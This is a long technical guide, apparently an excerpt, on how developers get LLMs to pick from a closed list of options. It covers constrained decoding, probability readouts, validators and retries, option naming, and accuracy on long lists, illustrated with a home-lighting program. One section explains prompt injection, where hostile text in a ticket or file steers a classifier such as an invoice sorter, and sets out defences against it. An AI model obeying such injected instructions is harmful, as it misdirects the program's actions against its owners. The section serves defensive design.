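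| `hall_light` | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| `living_floor_lamp` | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| `living_ceiling` | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The first token is `living` with a probability of 0.55, because three of the five replies start that way. The mask allows it, since two real lights also start with `living`. The software blocks `reading` only at the next step, when it can no longer go back to `study`, so the whole 0.55 goes to the two living-room lights. The program switches on the floor lamp, although the model gave the desk lamp ten times the probability of the floor lamp.

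The correct answer has kept its 0.40, as follows from the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, while the wrong one has gone from 0.04 to 0.44. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from product search. A customer wants soccer shoes, and the shop's list contains "used soccer shoes" and "soccer gloves" but not "soccer shoes". Masking raises the probability of the used shoes from 0.324 to 0.36 and that of the gloves from 0.06 to 0.60.

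The distortion can be large even with simple rules. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar that permits 17 five-digit strings: 00000 and the 16 strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. A model that gives every string of five zeros and ones the same probability should produce each permitted string 1/17 of the time. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because half of its replies start with 0 and the grammar allows only one way to finish them.

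Özgü and colleagues correct for this with a small trained model that estimates, for each allowed token, how likely the text is to end up valid. On average, the results were four to five times closer to the model's own distribution over valid texts than with plain masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Nobody needs such a correction for four lights. The program can compare the probabilities of the complete names, or give each light a one-token label with a different letter. With single letters there is only one choice to mask, so the model can't commit itself to a shared beginning. (Letters can also change the answer for another reason, because models respond to option names as well as to definitions.)

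### Reading the option probabilities

A program that has access to the token probabilities can skip the written reply. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, set out the formulas for three such readouts. In all of them, pᵢ is the probability of option i:

```
Label probability:     ℓᵢ = (1 / nᵢ) × log P(name of option i | prompt)
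                       pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

First token:           ℓᵢ = log P(first distinguishing token of option i | prompt)
                       pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Typed decision head:   pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)
```

The *label probability* readout scores each option name as a continuation of the prompt. A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long names tend to score lower. Dividing the logarithm of this product by the number of tokens compensates for this. Suppose `hall_light` has two tokens with probabilities 0.30 and 0.90, and `living_floor_lamp` has three with probabilities 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The products are 0.27 and 0.24, so `hall_light` scores higher. Exponentiating the length-corrected scores gives 0.52 and 0.62, so `living_floor_lamp` scores higher after the correction.

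The correction can end up favoring long names. Once a model has written `living_floor`, the token `_lamp` is nearly certain, and a predictable ending like this raises the name's average.

A *first-token* readout compares options only at the first token where their names differ. It needs a single step, but it can't distinguish `living_floor_lamp` from `living_ceiling`, because they have the same first token. It works well with letters or digits as labels, as long as no label is the start of another. In a list of keys from `o1` to `o150`, for example, `o1` is also the start of `o12`. Rafe and Das distinguish such keys by scoring each complete key, including the quotation mark that closes the field.

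A *typed decision head* is the added part of a typed decision model that produces its probabilities. In the design Azizi and colleagues describe, the software inserts a marker for each option into the input. The model computes a score zᵢ at every marker in a single pass, and a constant τ makes the probabilities flatter or sharper.

The alternative is to generate a reply and parse it:

| Readout | What the program receives | What can go wrong with the form |
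|---|---|---|
| Generate, then parse | text | extra words, a misspelled name, a code fence |
| Generate under a constraint | text that fits the schema | a reply cut off at the token limit |
| Label probability | a probability for each option | a bias towards short names or predictable endings |
| First token | a probability for each option | names that start with the same token |
| Typed decision head | a probability for each option | a list too long for the model's input |

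Reading the probabilities prevents format errors, but it doesn't make the model better at the task. On CLINC-150, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.912 this way, against 0.907 for its written answers once Rafe and Das had accepted the untidy keys. On Banking77, Mistral-Small-24B did slightly worse when they read its probabilities (0.662 against 0.679). Accuracy also depends on which text the program scores. When Rafe and Das scored CLINC-150's option definitions instead of the short keys, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 0.782 to 0.105.

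### Whether a fixed format lowers accuracy

Developers have long suspected that a model does worse when it has to answer in JSON. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this with ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. They compared free text with four formats, including JSON, each with and without constrained decoding.

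On the mathematics, science and logic tests, all six open-weight models did worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. They lost 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points without constrained decoding and 2.3 to 8.7 points with it. Asking for the format caused most of the loss. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed one without constrained decoding.

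The request raised the average scores of three of the four commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when its service enforced XML, another text format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the loss in accuracy to the constraint instead. In tests of three open models, the effect of requesting JSON ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The first two losses are no larger than the effects of the request, so the conclusion rests mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, an older model. Still, a loss of 25 points is a good reason to test the exact model a program will use before enforcing a schema.

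Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite. They argue that earlier comparisons changed the prompt and the expected format along with the decoder. With both held constant, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. In one task, which was to join the last letters of several names, one model reasoned freely and a second extracted the answer from its text. Constraining only the second step raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points on all six Qwen models in that comparison.

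The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they tested different situations. Lee and colleagues had a model work out a hard problem and produce the required format in the same reply. In the letter task by Nguyen and colleagues, the constraint applied to a short answer given after the reasoning was over. Matching "the lamp by the sofa" to an option is much closer to the second case, since the model writes only the name. None of these studies tested a simple matching call, but a large loss there would be surprising.

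Very small models may be an exception. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, keeping to a schema can be a substantial part of the work. A developer who wants to run the lights with such a model on a cheap device should first compare both readouts on real phrases.

### Letting the model reason first

If a request does need several steps of reasoning, the model should write them out before it answers. In a schema with the fields `reason` and `light`, `reason` should come first. The model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the choice can explain it but can't influence it.

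Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating answering from formatting. They either asked for an answer in free text and had the model reformat it in a second call, or switched on the model's reasoning mode. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) separates the two steps within a single call. The model reasons without restrictions until it writes a special trigger, and then the software applies the constraint. Every reply had a valid format, and the method used 5 to 20 extra tokens.

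Reasoning improves matching only slightly, as the benchmarks above suggested. On CLINC-150, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.928 with reasoning and 0.912 from its option probabilities without it. Reasoning also nearly eliminated the model's format failures, but a schema that lists the options does that for much less money.

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning can also use up the token limit, so the reply stops before the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a Qwen model once seemed to have an accuracy of 0.272 for this reason. A program should log cut-off replies separately from wrong ones.

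### How well structured-output services keep to a schema

Many providers offer structured output. The developer sends a schema with the request, and the provider ensures, or at least tries to ensure, that the reply matches it.

Current services usually return output that fits the schema, provided they accept the schema. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports a test that sent 2,761 prompts to GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the providers' schema mode, with the strict setting off. GPT-5.6 met the schema in 98.8% of its completed calls. Across both services, 245 calls failed because the provider rejected the schema. In 132 of these, the schema was too large or hit a limit when the provider compiled it, and in 89 it used an unsupported form of the rule about additional fields. Nearly all the rejections must have come from the Claude service, since GPT-5.6 needed the test's fallback mode for only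 three calls. A schema with one field and five permitted values is unlikely to hit any of these limits.

The software around the model also affects how often its replies are valid. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested six Python set-ups on five business tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. Two of them, PydanticAI and LangGraph, produced valid replies every time. The rate for the provider's own library was only 38.8%, but that figure seems to come from a fault in the run. Each item ran three times, and on three tasks the library's success rate was exactly one in three. The same set-up scored 100% in a smaller follow-up.

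A valid reply can still contain a wrong answer. In one task, the model classifies a support request and proposes a tool, much like a matching call. Automatic scoring flagged 175 of the 551 valid replies as falling short of a correct answer, although nobody had yet checked these flags by hand. In a task that involved extracting fields from invoices and complaints, it flagged 642 of 1,194 valid replies. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also notes that constrained decoding ensures valid syntax but doesn't make the values correct.

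### Validators and retries

A *validator* is ordinary code that checks a reply before the program acts on it. It remains useful with constrained decoding, because some rules don't fit in a schema. Suppose the call returns a room and a light. A JSON schema can list the permitted rooms and lights, but checking that the light is in that room is easier in code. The validator looks up the light's room and rejects a reply that pairs `study` with `living_floor_lamp`.

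When a reply fails, the program can try again and tell the model what was wrong:

```
repeat at most 2 times:
    reply = ask_model(request)
    light = read_field("light", strip_fence(reply))

    if light in lights or light == "none":
        return light

    add to request: "The field 'light' must be one of: " + names(lights) + ", none"

return FAILED
```

Resending the same request without the extra line is often pointless, since a model with fixed settings will usually repeat its mistake. The message also has to identify the right mistake. In Verma's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually produced a valid reply for 451 of the 475 steps it had failed at first. In the other 24, a text field was too long on every attempt, but while the reply was in a code fence, the error message reported only unreadable JSON, not the length.

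Across all the models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages hid a second error in this way. Verma recommends removing the fence before writing the message, but hasn't tested whether this reduces retries.

Retries don't help much when they don't address the cause of the error. In a small test by Shapiro and colleagues, allowing retries with the CrewAI library raised the average number of calls per request from 1.00 to 2.20, but the share of valid replies stayed at 60%. Extra validators in PydanticAI raised the average quality score on the support-request task only from 0.920 to 0.933. Every reply on that task already had a valid form, and no validator can determine which of two existing lamps the user meant.

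The program should limit the number of attempts, since a user won't wait for a fifth one. If the last attempt fails, the program should return `FAILED` to show that it couldn't read an answer. This value should be separate from `none`, which means that, according to the model, no option on the list was suitable.

### When the input comes from a stranger

So far, the input has come from someone who wants the right lamp, but a support ticket, web page or invoice may come from someone who wants the program to do something else. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions for the model into the text it has to process. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) attribute this vulnerability to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, as ordinary language.

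A closed list greatly limits the damage a hostile phrase can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend using the model like a "switch" statement, a piece of code that selects one of several fixed branches. Whatever the phrase contains, the lighting program can only turn on one of four lights, or none.

However, the list doesn't determine which item comes back. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a program that asks a model whether each file is an invoice and then emails the invoices to the accounts department. A malicious file can't change the recipient, but it can still cause the model to classify it as an invoice. Similarly, someone who writes a support ticket may be able to push it into the urgent queue. If one of the options is `approve_refund`, the closed list offers very little protection without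 an eligibility check like the one in the refund program described earlier.

The basic defence has three parts. The called model has no tools, so it can't send, delete or buy anything. The developer fixes the schema in advance, and nothing in the input can change it. If the reply doesn't fit the schema, the call returns an explicit failure value that triggers no action. Returning a failure value also rules out the silent default from the beginning of the section, which an attacker could select by causing an unreadable reply.

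A `reason` field weakens this protection because it lets the model return any text, including text from the attacker. The program can store the reason for a developer to read, but shouldn't pass it to another model that has tools.

Girrens and Wang's SPA system applies similar principles to whole agents. One model plans all the steps before the program reads any outside text, and a separate model without authority handles that text. If any check fails, the system stops instead of carrying out part of the plan. No attack succeeded in a standard set of simulated attacks. But turning on the information flow checks reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require outside text to influence an action. Sorting tickets is one such task, because the customer's words have to decide the queue. The developer can only limit what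 each queue is allowed to do.

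## Naming and defining the options

A closed list limits what the program can do, but the choice among its items depends largely on how the developer describes them. The model often receives an option's name and definition joined by a colon:

```
study_desk_lamp: the small lamp on the desk in the study
```

The name `study_desk_lamp` and its definition agree until the family moves the lamp to the bedroom. The developer then changes the definition to "the small lamp on the bedside table" but keeps the name, because other parts of the program use it. If somebody asks for "the study light", the name fits and the definition doesn't. Many models will choose the option based on its name, though most developers would expect them to follow the definition, since it contains the rule.

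### Too little and too much description

An under-described option lacks the fact that would tell it apart from its neighbours:

```
lamp_1: a lamp
lamp_2: a lamp
```

"The lamp by the sofa" fits both of these options equally well. When Azizi and colleagues gave the open typed decision model VON two options with identical definitions, it returned a probability of exactly 0.5 for each. A program that reads option probabilities can detect such a tie. If the model writes its answer instead, it picks one of the names, and the program turns on that lamp without detecting the tie.

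Adding the room to each definition solves the problem, but the room will no longer be enough to identify a lamp if the user adds a second one to the living room. The details a definition needs depend on the other options, so the developer should reread the whole list whenever it changes.

Names can also give too little information. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested two releases of Ru-Jev, a small Russian-language decision model, on the same 1,000 requests to a virtual assistant, changing only the wording of the options. Ru-Jev receives a single text per option, with no separate definition. Each request came with five options, so guessing would score 0.20.

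| Wording of the options | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Russian words | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| Descriptive sentences | 0.939 | 0.958 |
| Department names | 0.835 | 0.869 |
| Jargon borrowed from English | 0.633 | 0.855 |
| Three-letter abbreviations | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Codes with no stated meaning | 0.265 | 0.270 |

The later release was trained on more wordings per option, which probably explains its gain on jargon, though the releases differ in other ways too. The extra wordings didn't help with abbreviations or codes. The ordinary words had an advantage because they were in both releases' training data. The descriptive sentences did about as well, even though they hadn't appeared there word for word. A company whose support queues are named with codes therefore has to explain those codes in the definitions.

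The opposite mistake is to write down everything:

```
living_floor_lamp: a dimmable standing lamp with a brass foot and a warm
    bulb, good for reading, in the living room next to the sofa
study_desk_lamp: a small dimmable lamp with a warm bulb, good for reading,
    on the study desk, which you can see from the living-room sofa
```

Both definitions now mention a sofa, reading and a warm bulb. The deciding fact, which lamp stands next to the sofa, comes at the end of many other details. These details are true, but most apply to both lamps and make the definitions more alike. With a long list of options, the model's input limit may also cut off definitions this long.

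Definitions should be about equally specific, too. In one of their tests, Azizi and colleagues first defined one of two options, labeled A and B, with a precise rule and the other with the catch-all "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters changed one model's accuracy by 6.6 points and another's by 15.3. The researchers traced this to a bias toward the more specific definition. When they replaced the catch-all with an explicit opposite of the rule, the differences shrank to 0.2 and 3.0 points.

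A developer who describes three lights in detail and the fourth as "other light" may create the same preference. "The light in the entrance hall" would be a better description, even if no other light could be confused with it.

### What the model needs to know about the situation

A definition should contain the facts about an option that stay the same, and the context should contain the facts that change from call to call. For example, "turn off the lamp" has one sensible answer if only the floor lamp is on. "The other one" depends on the previous command, "this light" depends on where the user is standing, and "my lamp" in a shared house depends on who is speaking.

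One check is to show the complete request to someone who has never been in the house. If they can't tell which light the family calls "the lantern", the model can only guess. That name then belongs in the definition of `hall_light`, because it applies to every call.

Irrelevant context can do harm. Azizi and colleagues cite one study that changed the decisions of typed decision models by adding natural-sounding context, and another that did so by appending an unverified opinion. The home program shouldn't send a week of conversation, because a remark praising the ceiling light could affect which option the model picks.

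### When the name contradicts the definition

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested whether a model follows an option's name or its definition by making the two conflict. They used 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invoices, agents' logs, security alerts and customer conversations. One question was whether a log requires human review. The option `no` was defined as "No human attention is warranted", and `yes` as "A human should inspect this run". The researchers then swapped the two definitions, so that `yes` meant nobody had to look, and changed nothing else.

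A model that follows the definitions should now answer with the other name. If it keeps giving the same name, it has switched to the opposite definition, and the researchers counted this as a flip. They tested Jev and two open models, Laya and Open-Jev, with several pairs of names:

| Option names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| false / true | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
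| rejected / accepted | 45.8% | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

With yes/no names, Laya's flip rate was 70.4 percentage points higher than with 0/1. Exchanging the definitions therefore did little damage by itself when the names had no meaning of their own. Random strings such as `xg6a6` behaved much like digits. Letters aren't neutral for every model, since Open-Jev's flip rate with A/B was 26.0%, although it answered these questions poorly even before the exchange.

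The conflict made Laya less certain and also made it tend to rank the cases backwards. Its AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, fell from 93.8% to 23.2%. Guessing gives 50%. Changing the threshold can't correct such a ranking.

There were no type errors in any condition, so the home program's `reply in lights` check would have accepted all of the flipped answers.

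Rafe and Das ran a similar test on more models, including general language models. They kept the definitions in place and exchanged the words `yes` and `no`. These are the flips per hundred answers on the yes-or-no questions of their workflow set:

| Model | Flips per hundred |
|---|---|
| Laya, English version | 91.3 |
| Jev | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B | 40.3 to 48.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.2 |
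| Kev-0.8B | 14.3 |
| Kev-9B, Nimble-9B, decider-2b and this-that-model-1.0 | 4.2 to 6.5 |

Jev changed only 1.3 answers per hundred when the researchers repeated identical requests, so chance explains very little of its 50.5 changes per hundred. It changed at most 2.5 answers per hundred when the names were digits or random strings. Laya's figure is harder to interpret because this version ranked the cases slightly worse than chance even with the names the right way round.

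General language models have this problem too. Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate model without task training in the earlier comparison, flipped about one answer in six. Replacing a decision model with a larger language model may therefore not solve it.

Few programs contain a `yes` that means no, so the exchange is a stress test, but milder conflicts between an option's name and its definition are common. The moved desk lamp is one. Another is a queue called `urgent` whose definition covers only customers on a certain plan who can't log in. An angry message about a typo on an invoice fits the name but not the definition.

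### How much each text contributes

Sun and colleagues showed which text a model tends to follow when the two conflict. Azizi and colleagues also measured how much each text contributes when the two agree. They tested three versions of Laya, VON and several general language models on 833 examples from three public tasks, one about the sentiment of film reviews and two about whether one text follows from another.

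Deleting every definition barely changed the accuracy of the version called laya-typed-decisions, which scored 0.8559 without definitions and 0.8487 with them. When the researchers renamed the options A, B and so on, the model scored 0.7971 with definitions and 0.5690 without them. The definitions were therefore useful, but the model made hardly any use of them when it also had meaningful names. When each definition was paired with the name of a different class, accuracy fell to 0.1357 and the model's confidence became misleading.

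On such tasks, a good name defines an option almost completely. A model can sort film reviews without being told what `positive` means, so these results can't show what happens when a company has its own rule for what an option covers.

PolicyBench tests that case. It consists of support tickets that a program generates from templates with six controlled attributes. Seven policies determine which tickets to escalate, such as those from Enterprise customers who ask for money back. The policy appears only in an option definition. The program sets each ticket's attributes, so it can compute the right answer exactly. Both answers are equally common, so guessing scores 0.5.

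Changing only the option names, from `escalate` and `hold` to A and B, raised laya-typed-decisions' score by 0.1511, from 0.7420 to 0.8931. Two general language models gained about as much, 0.1203 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1531 for Mistral-7B.

Correct names probably did worse than letters because they made the model rely less on the ticket. When the options were named `escalate` and `hold`, 63.4% of laya-typed-decisions's answers matched the one it gave for an empty ticket, compared with 52.4% when the options were letters. A model that got every ticket right would match its empty-ticket answer half the time.

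It is hard to predict whether a misleading option name will lower or raise accuracy, and a developer can't assume that a mildly misleading name will do only mild harm. Attaching `escalate` and `hold` to the wrong definitions lowered the accuracy of the standard version of Laya from 0.791 to 0.530 but raised that of laya-typed-decisions from 0.742 to 0.836.

### One line of code

VON's answers were identical whatever the options were called. The reason is a difference in one expression in the code that writes the request into the model's input, a step known as *rendering*. For the desk lamp, the two systems would write:

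```
Laya:   study_desk_lamp: the small lamp on the desk in the study
VON:    the small lamp on the desk in the study
```

VON uses the name only to label the answer it returns. Azizi and colleagues changed this expression in both directions, removing the names from Laya's input and adding them to VON's. They left the weights and the decision head alone. The first three columns of figures are for PolicyBench and the last two for the public tasks:

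| Model and input | `escalate` / `hold` | A / B | Names exchanged | Public tasks, right names | Public tasks, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laya-typed-decisions, as released | 0.742 | 0.893 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.136 |
| laya-typed-decisions, names removed | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| VON, as released | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| VON, names added | 0.875 | 0.908 | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.228 |

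Removing the names made all three versions of Laya completely insensitive to them. Adding the names to VON caused the same collapse on the public tasks that Laya had shown. But removing them lowered laya-typed-decisions' score by about four points on the public tasks, where the names carry useful information.

Rafe and Das's software joined neutral keys such as `o12` to the definitions for this-that-model-1.0. When they left the keys out, the model's accuracy on CLINC-150 rose from 0.863 to 0.932, level with Jev, but its accuracy on the workflow set fell by 1.1 points. Even a meaningless key can evidently lower accuracy, so a developer who compares models should also record how the software renders the options.

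### Is the decision head to blame?

Azizi and colleagues present their result as evidence against an earlier explanation, which they attribute to Sun and colleagues, that the typed decision head makes a model follow names. They cite a version of Sun and colleagues' paper with "constrained decision head" in its title. A later version of that paper suggests only that the head may explain why the effect is larger in Laya than in Open-Jev. Laya takes each option's score from a single marker. Open-Jev averages over all the option's tokens, so a one-word name has little weight next to a long definition.

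There is strong evidence that the typed decision head is not the main cause of the effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B show the effect without one, and the change to VON altered its behavior while its head stayed the same. The change to Laya is weaker evidence than it seems, because any model will ignore a name it never receives.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, looked inside Laya to find where the name takes effect. In 951 synthetic questions, they moved each option's name to the next option's definition. The released model chose the option with the right name but the wrong definition for 52.7% of the questions, and a version the researchers had trained further on their own examples did so for 58.8%.

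Laya processes text in a stack of 28 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every token take in information from other tokens. The researchers blocked attention from each option's marker to that option's name in layers 14 to 17 of the further-trained version. On a sample of 320 questions, the share of answers that followed the name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names barely changed, at 90.0% against 90.3%. Blocking attention from the marker to the definition in the same layers raised the share that followed the name to 86.2%.

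The researchers also tested the head itself. When they skipped its two processing layers, accuracy with the original names fell by less than a point. They had also trained another version of Laya to follow names much less. Copying that version's head into the name-following version changed nothing, but copying either half of its main layers roughly halved the names' effect. So in Laya, the name influences the decision before the head runs.

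The version that followed names less had trained on extra copies of some questions with changed option names. In some copies the names were letters or random strings, and in others they stood next to the wrong definitions. This training reduced name-following from 58.8% to 10.9%. Using only the copies with letters or random strings reduced it to 51.6%, while using only those with misplaced names reduced it to 6.8%. Presumably a model learns to prefer the definition only from examples in which a meaningful name is wrong. The training carried over only partly to lists that a model hadn't seen, where a separately trained pair of versions followed the name in 68.2% of cases without the extra copies and 27.3% with them.

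The trained model still used the names. When the researchers blocked its attention to the definitions, name-following returned to 55.9%. The definitions had come to outweigh the names, but the names could still affect the model's choice when a definition is short or vague.

These findings all come from one model family and four short lists of options. Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions in advance, and nine were wrong, including the one about where in the model the names would matter. Other models may not use the same layers.

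In the results of Rafe and Das, Kev-9B and decider-2b rarely flipped, even though they receive each name joined to its definition, as Laya does. On two sets of questions about Wikipedia discussions, the models they were trained from flipped far more often. On one of these sets, the base model of decider-2b changed nearly every answer, while decider-2b changed almost none. A name can influence the answer only if the rendering includes it, and the model's training largely determines how much weight the name gets. With a closed model such as Jev, outsiders can't see whether the rendering includes the name or how much weight the model gives it.

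### The two-call test

Developers can find out how names affect their own model without access to its weights. Azizi and colleagues propose asking the same question twice and changing only the option names:

```
call 1:  living_floor_lamp: the standing lamp next to the living-room sofa
         living_ceiling:    the ceiling light in the living room
         study_desk_lamp:   the small lamp on the desk in the study
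         hall_light:        the light in the entrance hall

call 2:  A: the standing lamp next to the living-room sofa
         B: the ceiling light in the living room
         C: the small lamp on the desk in the study
         D: the light in the entrance hall
```

1. Send call 1 and store the probability of each option.
2. Send call 2 with the same phrase, context, instructions and order of options.
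3. Compare the probabilities definition by definition: `living_floor_lamp` with A, `living_ceiling` with B, and so on.
4. With a hosted model, send call 1 again as well. The difference between two identical calls shows how much the service varies by itself.

If the two calls give identical probabilities, the model probably receives only the definitions, as VON does. Each definition must then be sufficient without the name. If the probabilities differ by more than they do between two identical calls, the names affect the answer.

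The test is worth repeating on a few dozen real phrases, particularly if the model returns only text and the program can't compare probabilities. On PolicyBench, laya-typed-decisions changed 19.0% of its decisions when the options were named A/B instead of `escalate`/`hold`, Qwen2.5-7B changed 20.0%, and VON changed none.

Because the test needs no correct answers, it is easy to run, but it can't show which set of names is better. The developer needs some labelled phrases to decide that. A model that can't do the task at all may also give nearly the same wrong answer in both calls and appear stable.

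### Four remedies and what they gained

Azizi and colleagues measured four remedies on PolicyBench. For laya-typed-decisions, which started at 0.742 with `escalate` and `hold`, the results were:

| Remedy | Accuracy | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the options A and B | 0.893 | none |
| Correct for the answer to an empty input | 0.781 | one call per question, stored |
| Tell the model to ignore the names | 0.756 | one sentence in the instructions |
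| Set aside cases where two sets of names disagree | 0.892 on the 81% that remain | a second call for every input |

Renaming the options to letters gave the full gain of 0.1511 without extra calls. The code can keep its own names, since it only needs a table that maps each letter back to its name, such as A to `living_floor_lamp`. On the three public tasks, however, letters lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, because the class names there were useful.

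Correcting for an empty input is meant to remove a preference that the model has before it receives any evidence. The program sends the question once with an empty phrase and context, and divides later answers by the result:

```
corrected(option) = [ p(option | phrase) / p(option | empty) ] / sum over all options
```

Suppose the model is biased toward the ceiling light and, with an empty input, gives the four lights probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, in list order. For "the lamp by the sofa", it returns 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, so the program would turn on the ceiling light. Dividing each of these by the same light's empty-input probability gives 2.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.51, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.13, so the floor lamp now ranks first.

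The correction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.789 to 0.863 but lowered VON's to 0.500, which is no better than guessing. VON's answer to an empty input already reflects the definitions, so the division cancels out their effect. Azizi and colleagues therefore recommend the correction only for models whose answers depend on the names. But the standard version of Laya meets that condition, and its accuracy still fell from 0.791 to 0.716, so the developer has to check the correction on labelled phrases.

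Instructing the model to treat the names as arbitrary gained only 1.4 points. It seems to be a poor substitute for changing them.

The last remedy uses the two-call test on every input. The program accepts an answer when both sets of names lead to the same definition and sets the case aside when they don't. About 90% of the cases set aside were wrong, and these cases included two thirds of all the errors. But renaming gave almost the same accuracy on every ticket with only one call. Comparing two sets of names is therefore mainly useful when the meaningful names have to stay.

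### Choosing between meaningful and neutral names

Meaningful names help when they are true and contain information that the definitions lack. They matter most when someone else wrote the definitions in a hurry. Sun and colleagues tested the model Laya on 683 questions with 3 to 16 options, and replacing the option names with letters lowered its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Sun and colleagues treat this result as evidence only of the effect's direction, because Laya also did poorly with the original names.

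The loss can be much smaller when the definitions are good. Khan and colleagues' further-trained Laya lost about one point when letters replaced the option names. Rafe and Das found that Jev scored 0.736 on the workflow set with the original names and 0.732 with neutral keys. A developer who uses Jev and has written complete definitions probably loses little by choosing neutral names.

Neutral names are the better choice when the rule is the company's own and an ordinary word would suggest a different one. For the `urgent` queue, the program could show the model this:

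```
A: the customer is on the Business plan and has been unable to log in
B: the customer is on another plan, or is able to log in
```

Meaningful names suit the four lights because `hall_light` describes the light correctly, users say things like "hall light", and no hidden rule is involved. If the desk lamp moves to the bedroom, the developer should change both the name that the model receives and the definition. The rest of the program can keep using `study_desk_lamp`.

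Yes-or-no questions need extra care, because `yes` and `no` caused some of the largest effects. The definition of `yes` should always describe the case where the answer is yes. If the question changes, both definitions have to change. In the interfaces that Azizi and colleagues studied, each level of a score question has only one text, so the developer can't give it a neutral name and a separate definition.

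Negated questions cause a problem that renaming doesn't solve. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, which should reverse the answers. All four typed decision models mostly returned about the same probability as before. The accuracy of laya-typed-decisions fell from 0.642 to 0.358, and a warning about the negation made no difference. VON, which ignores names, fell from 0.738 to 0.263. The program should ask "Does the user want to change a light?" and reverse the answer in code if it needs the opposite.

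## Matching against long lists

Suppose the home program is used in an office building with 150 lights. The code hardly changes, but the matching call gets harder. More lights fit a phrase almost equally well, because the building has several sofas with a lamp beside each. Every request has to include 150 definitions, which may not all fit in a small model's context window. The right light may also be far down the list, where some models are less likely to pick it.

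### Accuracy as the list grows

Rafe and Das measured these effects together by giving each model the same 600 CLINC-150 requests with lists of 5, 20, 50 and 150 options. Every list contained the right intent and a random selection of wrong ones, and each longer list included all the options from the shorter ones.

| Model | 5 options | 20 | 50 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.942 |
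| Jev | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.957 | 0.913 |
| decider-2b | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Kev-9B | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.978 | 0.955 | 0.875 | 0.728 |
| Laya, English version | 0.932 | 0.852 | 0.020 | refused |

With five options, the first five models were within two points of each other in accuracy. With 150, they were more than 21 points apart, so a trial on a short list can't show which model will be accurate on a long one. Jev's error rate rose from 1 in 100 to almost 9 in 100 between the two list lengths. Changing the random selection of wrong intents moved Jev's accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

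The decline may be regular enough to estimate in advance. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya with 2 to 35 options and fitted this formula, where K is the number of options:

```
log( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) ) = a − c × log(K − 1)
```

The constant a comes from the accuracy with two options, and c measures how quickly accuracy falls. If every wrong option were an equally strong competitor, c would be 1. The fitted values of c were between 0.68 and 0.88.

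A model that is right 97% of the time with two options has odds of 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32 to 1, of being right. With 12 options and c = 0.75, those odds shrink by a factor of 11^0.75, or about 6, and accuracy falls to 84%. With 24 options, accuracy falls to 75%.

Khan and colleagues fitted the formula on lists of up to six options, and it predicted accuracy on lists of 16 to 24 options to within 1.2 points on average. It overestimated accuracy on a list of 35 labels taken from five sets of questions, predicting 50% and 69% for two versions of Laya that scored 42% and 54%.

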